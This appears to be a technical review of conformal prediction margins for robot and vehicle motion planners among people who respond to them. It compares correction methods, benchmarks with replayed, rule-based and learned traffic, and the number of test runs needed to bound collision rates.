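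They tested the planner on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 simulations for each target failure level. At a 5% target failure level, the drone avoided the frisbee whenever the optimisation had a solution, and passed 36% to 45% closer to it than with planners that used two other estimates of uncertainty. But the optimisation had a solution in only 81% of cases, compared with 90% and 98% for the others. Because a frisbee doesn't react to a drone, the test shows that the method copes with a poor predictor, but doesn't show whether it copes with people who respond.

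### Giving serious misses more weight

The standard update treats a slightly wrong prediction about a distant pedestrian in the same way as one that leads to a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They replace $e_t$ in the update with

$$L_t = e_t\,(1 + \beta c_t) ,$$

where $c_t$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how badly the system broke its safety constraint, and $\beta$ sets how much severity matters. With $\beta = 5$ and the same target and step size as before, a harmless miss still lowers the level by 0.045. A miss with severity 0.8 lowers it by 0.245, from 0.1 to −0.145. The margin goes straight to its maximum and stays there for about 29 steps.

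By the same argument as before, the long-run average of $L_t$ equals the target $\varepsilon$ if the optimisation always has a solution. The system therefore breaks its constraint in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, and the average severity over all steps is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$, or 0.02 here. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, violations were substantially less frequent and less severe on average than with the standard update. However, they tested a single system with unknown, changing dynamics, not a car among pedestrians. The larger correction also comes only after a serious violation, so it does more to protect people the car meets later than the person involved in that violation.

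### Reweighting old runs

Off-policy prediction uses data recorded under one policy to predict what will happen under another. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) extends it to the paths of several interacting agents.

Suppose when someone is waiting at the kerb, the old controller brakes with probability 0.8 and holds its speed with probability 0.2, while the new controller does each with probability 0.5. In 100 encounters recorded with the old controller, the car braked in 80 and held its speed in 20. The team gives each braking run a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each run at held speed a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so that each group counts as 50 runs. If the prediction error exceeded 0.6 m in four of the braking runs and six of the others, a margin of 0.6 m had 90% coverage under the old controller, and the weighted runs give 82.5%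 for the new one.

For a run with many decisions, the weight is a product over the time steps:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u_t \mid x_t, y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_t \mid x_t, y_t)} ,$$

where $\pi(u_t \mid x_t, y_t)$ is the probability that a controller chooses command $u_t$ in that situation. The probability of a run also depends on how the other agents respond, but that factor is the same under both controllers and cancels. The team therefore needs no response model for the weights. It needs a record of the ego agent's commands and the probability with which each controller would have chosen them. The others' policies must stay the same, so the method doesn't cover what people learn about the new controller.

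Conformal prediction also has to give a weight to the new run, which hasn't happened yet. Kuipers and colleagues use the largest weight that any plausible run could have. If that maximum is correct, the predicted region contains the paths of all the agents with at least the chosen probability. But they have to estimate the maximum by simulating the new controller with a learned model of the other agents, and if the estimate is too low, the region is too small.

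The weights fail if the new controller does things the old one never did. If the old car never edged forward in front of a waiting pedestrian, the weight for that action has a zero denominator, and no recording shows how people respond to it. This problem is common with MPC, which normally gives the same command every time in the same situation, so almost any change to it produces commands that had zero probability before.

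Kuipers and colleagues note that adding random noise to the old controller's commands avoids zero probabilities. The team has to add the noise when it records the runs, and the noise doesn't help much if the controller changes a lot. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s and the new controller commands 0.5 m/s more, a typical new command is about 270,000 times as likely under the new controller as under the old one. The old runs will probably include no such command, and a new run with that weight outweighs all of them together, so the margin becomes infinite. Small ratios also multiply over time, so twelve decisions with a ratio of 2.5 each give a weight of about 60,000.

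In one of Kuipers and colleagues' simulations, three agents moved to cover three landmarks, and the ego agent's new policy had an added tendency to move downwards. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below its 95% coverage target when this tendency had a probability of 10%. The reweighted version met the target up to a probability of 20%, then fell below it because the estimated maximum weight was too low. Its prediction regions were infinite in up to 6.6% of the test cases.

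In the other simulation, a car raced two opponents while its controller chose more and more of its actions at random. At the largest shift reported, coverage was 93.0% without reweighting and 95.5% with it. The opponents followed preset racing lines, so they responded little to the car. The regions in both tests also include the ego agent's own path, so part of the lost coverage may come from the change in how that agent moved.

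### Allowing for any change up to a given size

The correction based on total variation distance, described earlier, widens the margin to cover every error distribution within a set distance of the old one. The same idea works with other distances. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the divergence of the new errors from the old ones is at most $\rho$, the margin keeps its coverage when the team sets it at the higher level $q$ that solves

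$$(1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{q} + \varepsilon\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{1-q} = \rho ,$$

apart from a small correction for the number of runs. In the example with 99 errors and a 90% target, $\rho = 0.05$ gives a level of about 97% and a margin of 0.97 m. If $\rho$ is more than about 0.14, 99 runs are too few.

The divergence is infinite if any of the new errors fall where there were none before. This happens in the example when the new controller adds 0.3 m to every error, because errors above 0.99 m had never occurred. Prashar calls this need for overlap a major limitation and suggests a Wasserstein distance instead. Rahaman and colleagues use a version of this distance equal to the furthest any error has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 0.3 m, which again gives the required margin of 1.20 m.

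All of these guarantees depend on knowing the distance, and recordings from the old controller don't reveal it. Prashar assumes that errors grow as the ego car gets closer to the other agent:

$$R_{\text{new}} = \frac{R_{\text{old}}}{1 - a\,e^{-d^2/2h^2}} ,$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. With the values in the thesis ($a = 0.2$ and $h = 8$), errors are 20% larger at a distance of 5 m. The planner scales the old errors by this formula, estimates the divergence between the two sets and widens the margin accordingly. The guarantee holds only if the real change is no larger than the formula implies. If the formula were exactly right, the team could simply multiply the margin by 1.2. The divergence also protects against other changes of the same size, but that size is still an assumption.

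Prashar tested the planner among simulated vehicles trained on real traffic, after changing their speeds by up to 20%.

| Planner | Coverage (target 80%) | Time steps in a collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70% | 22% |
| Correction when a detector reports unusual behaviour | 77% | 16% |
| Constant worst-case correction | 93% | 24% |

The constant correction had the best coverage but the worst driving, because its wide margins often left no room on the road. The changes in speed did not depend on how close the ego car was, so the test is weak evidence for the formula.

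Rahaman and colleagues state that the size of a shift cannot be known without prior knowledge. Their method compares real errors with those from a generative model of the current conditions. If they have a few runs from those conditions, they estimate the distance between the two directly, or calculate an upper bound from how accurately the model removes noise from real data. If they have none, they pool runs from the most similar conditions they have seen.

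In their simulation, an ego car shared a two-lane corridor with two other agents under ten sets of conditions, five of which the generative model had not seen in training. With the added allowance, coverage stayed at the 90% target and safety was nearly perfect in all ten. The planner needed 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors per step, which kept computing time under half a second.

Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the ego agent to future work. For a new controller, the most similar recorded conditions would be those under an older controller, and pooling the two would require assuming that people respond to both controllers in nearly the same way.

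### A separate margin for each situation

A new controller changes how often each situation occurs, but it may not change what people do in each situation if the team describes situations in enough detail. For example, a faster car has more encounters at high speed, but people may treat it like any other car at that speed and distance. If so, the team can divide the situations into cells and compute a separate margin for each cell.

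In *Learning-Based Conformal Tube MPC for Safe Control in Interactive Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Gao and Yin (2025) divide the situations of a car approaching one pedestrian into 90 cells, one for each combination of 15 ranges of car speed, three ranges of predicted walking speed and two ranges of pedestrian position. For each cell, they calculate how far the pedestrian's velocity may differ from the prediction. The planner then adds up the possible movements step by step and avoids every position the pedestrian could reach.

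The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of cells. At 90% coverage, a cell with fewer than nine data points has an infinite margin. The guarantee also weakens with each predicted step, so 90% coverage at each of 20 steps gives only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, for all 20 together. Raising that to 90% requires at least 190 points per cell, or 17,100 for all 90 cells if they fill evenly. If each further pedestrian multiplied the number of cells by six, to cover six combinations of speed and position, five pedestrians would need 116,640 cells and over 22 million points. Points from the same crossing are also too similar to count as independent, so the requirement is higher still.

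In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the planner with 20-step predictions succeeded in 98.6% of runs according to the results table, but just over 91% according to the text. Without margins, the same planner succeeded in 75.9% of runs. Each decision took 6.9 seconds on average, and a car at 15 m/s travels over 100 m in that time.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) allows the error distribution to vary within a cell. It assumes that the total variation distance between the distributions in two situations is at most $L_R$ times the distance between the situations. For a cell of width $\Delta$, it computes the margin at the level $1-\varepsilon+L_R\Delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $L_R = 0.05$ per m/s, a cell 1 m/s wide needs a level of 90%, but a cell 3 m/s wide would need 100%. Smaller cells allow smaller margins but require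 more data, because halving the width in each of five dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 32.

Larger cells can also be less safe. Merging cells diluted the errors from fast encounters with many harmless slow ones, so the margin at high speed shrank and collisions increased. Setting $L_R$ to zero led to collisions in about 3.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% for a sufficiently large value.

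The researchers calibrated the region-wise planner on 200,000 simulated examples and compared it with a planner using adaptive conformal prediction, in tests with one, five and nine pedestrians. With a simple model of the car, the region-wise planner succeeded in 99.5% to 100% of runs and the adaptive planner in 92.5% to 97%. When the car model included wind resistance, both succeeded every time, but the region-wise planner drove faster. The adaptive planner used a different optimiser, which may explain part of the gap.

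Like the other Lipschitz constants, $L_R$ cannot account for a pedestrian who switches abruptly from waiting to crossing, but a larger value in the affected cells protects against steep changes.

### Comparing the corrections

| Correction | Guarantee | Data | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Average coverage over a long run, one step ahead | Errors from the current run | Several misses in a row, or no feasible plan |
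| Adaptive, weighted by severity | Long-run limits on how often and how badly the system breaks its constraint | The same, plus a measure of severity | Margin repeatedly at its maximum |
| Off-policy | Coverage under the new controller, if the maximum weight is correct | Old runs with known command probabilities | A few runs with nearly all the weight, or infinite margins |
| Divergence-based | Coverage for any change within the assumed distance | Old runs, plus new runs or an assumption to set the distance | Too many misses on the road |
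| Region by region | Coverage in each cell, if behaviour varies little within it | Enough runs in every cell | Infinite margins, or misses concentrated in a few cells |

Off-policy and region-wise methods can reveal missing data before the new controller is deployed, because missing data makes their margins infinite. A divergence-based margin looks normal even if the assumed distance is far too small. Teams therefore need a monitor on the road if they use a divergence-based margin, rely on an estimated maximum weight, or assume that differences within cells are small.

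### When a monitor reports a shift

Prashar's detector flags a vehicle when its recent prediction errors exceed a threshold. A single alarm is weak evidence that behaviour has changed, because the detector flagged 21% of cases when the other vehicles behaved as recorded and 31% after the change in their speeds.

Counting misses over many encounters gives stronger evidence. With 90% coverage, a team expects five misses in 50 independent encounters, and the chance of ten or more is about 2.5%. If coverage has fallen to 60%, ten or more misses are almost certain.

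The car can't wait for 50 encounters if a nearby pedestrian is moving in a way the car did not predict. It should carry out a fallback manoeuvre that doesn't rely on the predictor, and this manoeuvre must be ready beforehand because the alarm comes only after the prediction has failed. Widening the margin at that moment may leave no feasible plan. Prashar's planner had to relax its distance constraint 20% of the time, even though it applied corrections only when the detector raised an alarm.

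If the count over many encounters confirms a shift, the operator should stop relying on the current margin and repeat the split-fleet comparison described earlier, running the previous controller on a random half of the cars. If misses return to their usual rate only in those cars, the whole fleet can go back to the previous controller while the team collects data for a safer update. If misses stay high in both halves, the old margin is no longer valid either.

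## Testing a planner against agents that respond

A monitor on the road can detect a shift only after people have encountered the new controller. A test can detect it before then, but only if the other agents in the test respond to the car roughly as people would. Common tests differ so much in this respect that switching tests can reverse the ranking of two planners.

### Replaying recorded traffic

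In log replay, a simulator puts the planner in place of the car that made a recording and moves everyone else exactly as they moved in the recording. The test therefore builds in the non-interactive assumption that others don't respond to the planner. *BARK* (2020), which presents an early simulator for comparing planners, points out that this limits what the test can show about interactive situations.

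Replay can be too harsh. Suppose the recorded driver crossed a junction at a steady speed, but the planner brakes for a cyclist. The car behind keeps to its recorded path and drives into the ego car. *CaRL* (2025) notes that even standing still can lead to a collision. In *CausalDrive* (2026), the replayed cars never slowed down when the ego car forced its way in front of them. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenes in which the ego car departs from the recording in a way that other drivers could reasonably cope with. Under replay, at least one car collided with the ego car in 83% of these scenes. The benchmark selects scenes for conflict, so the share in ordinary driving would be lower.

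Replay can also be too lenient. A recorded driver who made room for the original car makes the same room for the planner, even if the planner arrives a second later and has shown no sign of merging. A recorded pedestrian who waited at the kerb still waits when a more cautious planner stops for them. Recorded agents cannot take advantage of the car's caution, so replay cannot reproduce the effect that Millard-Ball predicts.

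Replay is least useful for checking a safety margin. If the predictor ignores the ego car, its errors on replayed pedestrians are the same for every controller. A margin that had 90% coverage under the old controller will have 90% coverage in replay under the new one, however strongly real pedestrians would respond to the new controller.

### Traffic that follows rules

The best-known comparison of replayed and reactive traffic uses the nuPlan simulator, which draws on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In each 15-second run, the planner earns up to 100 points for progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision, but gets zero if it causes a collision or leaves the road. According to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), nuPlan computes the score the same way for both kinds of traffic, so any difference in a planner's score comes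 from the traffic.

In nuPlan's reactive mode, other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) along the centre of their lanes. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react because, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the simulator, explains, their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. The reactive ranking therefore does not measure how well a planner handles pedestrians or cyclists who respond to it.

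Cars simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) respond only to the vehicle ahead. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how they ignore a car trying to move into their lane, then brake too hard once it is in front of them. They also leave large gaps and yield early, which an aggressive planner can exploit for a higher score.

### Learned traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM cars with cars driven by SMART, the network that INTERACT uses for its predictions. Over eight seconds, the SMART cars were on average 0.75 m from the recorded positions, compared with 9.6 m for the IDM cars. They then ran 13 planners in both kinds of traffic. The table shows some of the results on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, along with replay scores from earlier publications.

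| Planner | Replay | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| GameFormer (imitation and rules) | 81 | 82 | 78 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 94 | 80 | 76 |

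PlanTF scores nine points higher than the simple IDM planner under replay but five points lower in SMART traffic. Diffusion Planner loses its nine-point lead over GameFormer with the same change. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner both learned to imitate recorded drivers, so they do best when the traffic also follows the recording, and worse once the traffic leads them into situations missing from their training data. The human's recorded path loses 18 points, although the human originally drove well, because the path cannot adapt to traffic that now moves differently.

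The ranking changed more in the test of lane changes in dense traffic. When SMART cars replaced the IDM cars, PlanTF fell from 74 to 42, DTPP from 73 to 24, and CaRL, which had trained among IDM cars, from 66 to 29. The IDM planner came first with 53, although it cannot change lanes. This test had only ten scenes, so one failure can lower a planner's score by up to ten points.

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports another reversal. Its game-theoretic planner, BIBeR, chooses among candidate paths from SPDM, a planner that assumes other cars keep a constant velocity. On 30 lane changes, SPDM scored higher in IDM traffic (84 to 81), but BIBeR scored higher in SMART traffic (70 to 63). One likely reason is that BIBeR's learned predictor forecasts IDM cars poorly, while constant-velocity predictions are much more accurate for those cars. A planner's score therefore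 depends partly on how well its predictor suits the simulated traffic.

Two learned traffic models can also give different results. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion network to move the vehicles that interact most with the ego car, and replays the rest. A diffusion network generates movements by gradually removing noise. The next table compares four kinds of traffic on Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenes. The replay scores come from Distelzweig and colleagues, and the IDM and SMART scores come from Hagedorn and colleagues.

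| Planner | Replay | IDM | SMART | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 76 | 68 | 63 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 70 | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66 | 76 | 72 | 67 |
| PDM-Closed | 65 | 76 | 74 | 67 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from simplistic IDM cars and that nuPlan-R is fairer. But the nuPlan-R scores are all within four points of the replay scores and rank the planners in the same order. The human driver's recorded path also scores 86 in nuPlan-R, compared with 64 in SMART traffic. The nuPlan-R traffic probably stays close to the recordings, which would favour planners that imitate recorded drivers. The choice of scenes also matters, because Test14-hard consists of the scenes on which PDM-Closed did worst.

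When Hagedorn and colleagues simulated traffic with SMART, they always used the network's most likely movement, so the planner never faced a less likely response to its actions.

### Contests for realistic traffic

Waymo runs a public ranking of traffic models. Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains that entrants receive one second of recorded movement and simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every car, pedestrian and cyclist. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when what really happened is more probable under the simulations, based on features such as speed, distance to other objects and collisions. The 2025 version added red-light violations. Waymo held no formal contest in 2026, but the ranking remains open, according to its *Challenges*.

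On the 2024 version, the IDM scored 0.62 and SMART 0.76. SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). On the 2025 version, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports scores of 0.399 for constant velocity and 0.786 for SMART-R1, which is based on SMART.

A high realism score does not guarantee that simulated traffic is safe or competent. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collided more and completed fewer tasks than agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored 0.725. Each scene also has only one recorded outcome. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that noise in the observations makes the recorded vehicle seem to hit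 the edge of the road in about 6% of scenes, and simulated drivers that stay clear of the edge lose points in those scenes.

The main weakness of Waymo's contest for planner testing is that each entrant also simulates the ego car. Waymo requires a separate model for the ego car so that the traffic could in principle work with new driving software, but the contest never tries this. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) made the ego car follow its recorded path while a model called TrafficBots V1.5 controlled everyone else. In one scene, the ego car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind ran into it. In about a quarter of the 4,393 scenes, the realism score fell by more than 0.05, which was the gap between TrafficBots and the leading model. Schofield and colleagues propose taking random agents out of the model's control during training.

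Zhang and colleagues test the response of simulated cars directly by imposing an ego path that differs from the recording. They count how often the simulated cars cause collisions, leave the road or move in impossible ways. This tests whether the cars respond safely, but not whether they respond as people do. Cars that always gave way would do well in this test, but they would also make an aggressive planner look good.

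Recorded traffic cannot provide a standard for judging simulated agents' reactions to moves that the ego car never made, because it contains no responses to those moves. *ReactDrive* (2026) therefore asked people to compare generated videos of traffic, and the participants preferred its agents' reactions in 96% of comparisons. People can judge whether a reaction looks plausible, but they would probably miss an error of half a metre, which is enough to invalidate a safety margin.

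### People in simulators and on test tracks

Testing with real people removes the need for a traffic model but introduces the errors described earlier. People may misjudge distances in a simulator, may be bolder there or on a test track than on a street, and rarely take part long enough to learn how the car behaves.

Tests on public roads show how people really respond to the planner, but they risk real collisions, and Hagedorn and colleagues call it unsafe and unethical to evaluate a driving system there directly. A team can instead search for failures with simulated agents, check the simulation with a smaller number of trials with people, and leave road trials with a safety driver until last. For example, if slowing the robot shifts people's paths by 0.4 m per m/s in matched encounters but shifts simulated agents' paths by only 0.1 m per m/s, the simulator understates how much an update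 can reduce coverage.

### A test procedure

1. Freeze the controller, including its response model and safety margin. A new margin makes it a new version.
2. Choose scenes that resemble the place where the vehicle will operate, and keep some of them from the developers.
3. Run every scene with cooperative, indifferent and exploitative agents. Cooperative agents make room early. Indifferent agents move as if the ego vehicle were absent. Exploitative agents take whatever it concedes, for example by stepping out whenever it can still stop.
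4. Run the previous version on the same scenes with the same random numbers.
5. Record the five measures in the table below, separately for each kind of agent.
6. Repeat all of this after every update.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of encounters with a collision, and who caused it |
| Coverage | Share of encounters in which the true path stays inside the predicted region |
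| Completion | Share of runs that reach the goal within a time limit |
| Delay | Extra time compared with an empty street |
| Burden on others | Their extra braking, detours and waiting, compared with the same scene without the ego vehicle |

Testers can write simple agents of each kind or use a learned model with adjustable behaviour. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* describes one such model, which scores 0.71 for realism, somewhat below SMART-R1.

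Averaging over the three kinds of agent would hide the most important comparison, which is between cooperative and indifferent agents. If a controller never collides with cooperative agents but often collides with indifferent ones, the cooperative agents were avoiding the collisions. Indifferent agents may also run into a stationary vehicle from behind, so testers should count those collisions separately.

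### What the collision rate leaves out

Suppose three controllers each have 200 encounters with cooperative agents and 200 with indifferent ones, with these invented results:

| Controller | Collisions, cooperative | Collisions, indifferent | Runs completed, cooperative | Cooperative agents who brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until nobody is near | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Pushes in | 0 | 24 | 99% | 35% |
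| Edges forward, then decides | 0 | 1 | 93% | 4% |

A team that tested only with cooperative agents and counted only collisions would rate all three controllers as equal. If it added the indifferent agents but still counted only collisions, it would choose the controller that fails to complete most of its runs. Real planners can behave like that controller too. The crowd planner described earlier never collided but often timed out.

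nuPlan's score includes progress, so a stopped car loses points, but it has no term for how hard other drivers had to brake. In the earlier IDM example, a car that pulls in 12 m ahead forces the driver behind to brake hard. In a simulator this is a successful merge. On a road, it is a collision if that driver is looking at a phone.

### How many runs

If a controller collides in a fraction $p$ of encounters, the chance of no collision in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. After 200 runs without a collision, the highest rate that a team cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the solution of

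$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015 .$$

A planner that completes 200 test runs without a collision could still have a true collision rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, a delivery robot that met 100 people a day would hit about three of them every two days. After $n$ collision-free runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is about $3/n$, so a team needs about 3,000 such runs to rule out a rate above 0.1% at that confidence level.

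The team needs 200 runs with each kind of agent to get this limit for each. If it divides 200 runs among the three kinds, zero collisions in 67 runs is still consistent with a collision rate as high as 4.4%. The runs also have to be independent. If a team runs ten scenes twenty times each, and the scene almost always decides the outcome, it has closer to ten data points than 200, and zero collisions in ten is consistent with a rate as high as 26%.

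Comparing two versions takes more data. A team needs about 2,300 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Checking coverage takes fewer runs. With 200 runs, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a drop from 90% to 80% is easy to see. Coverage can therefore reveal a change in the other agents' behaviour long before the collision count does.

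Repeated testing makes it more likely that a controller will pass by chance. A controller with a true collision rate of 1% per run has a 13% chance of completing 200 runs without a collision. If a team keeps adjusting it without changing that rate, and tests ten versions on 200 fresh runs each, there is a 76% chance that at least one will pass. The team should therefore test the passing version on another set of unseen scenes before release.

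### Calibrating and testing with the same agents

Most of the conformal experiments described earlier used the same simulated agents to calibrate the margin and to test it. Such a test can reveal a mistake in the statistics or a shift that the method failed to allow for, but it cannot show whether real people respond differently from the simulated agents.

In the example where errors grew by a third of a metre for each metre of margin, recalibration settled at a margin of 1.35 m with 90% coverage. If errors for real people grow by half a metre per metre, the same margin gives only about 68% coverage among them. A test with the original agents will still show 90%, however many runs it includes.

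A planner can share a model with its test traffic in less obvious ways. INTERACT makes its predictions with SMART, and Distelzweig and colleagues reported its scores in IDM traffic. In SMART traffic, the planner would predict the other cars with the same network that drives them, so its predictions would be unrealistically good.

To break the circle, a team needs held-out response models, which nobody uses to train, tune or calibrate the controller:

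1. Assemble several response models that work in different ways, such as hand-written rules, a game-theoretic model, a learned network and a model fitted to matched encounters with people.
2. Develop and calibrate the controller with some of them, and keep the others back.
3. Test with the held-out models and report the worst result as well as the average.
4. If the controller fails, fix it using the development models or new data. Once a team has tuned against a held-out model, it needs a new one.

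Testing a planner among agents unlike those it trained with reveals failures like CaRL's fall from 66 to 29 in dense traffic, since CaRL had trained only among IDM cars. Pandya and colleagues did a similar check when they tested SLIDE with unfamiliar simulated humans.

The held-out models should differ in more than their architecture. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both overestimate the ego car's influence, as in the earlier merging example, and a controller that relies on this error would pass with either of them. A few dozen matched encounters with real people are a better check because they can show whether people give way as often as the networks predict, though they are far too few to establish a low collision rate.
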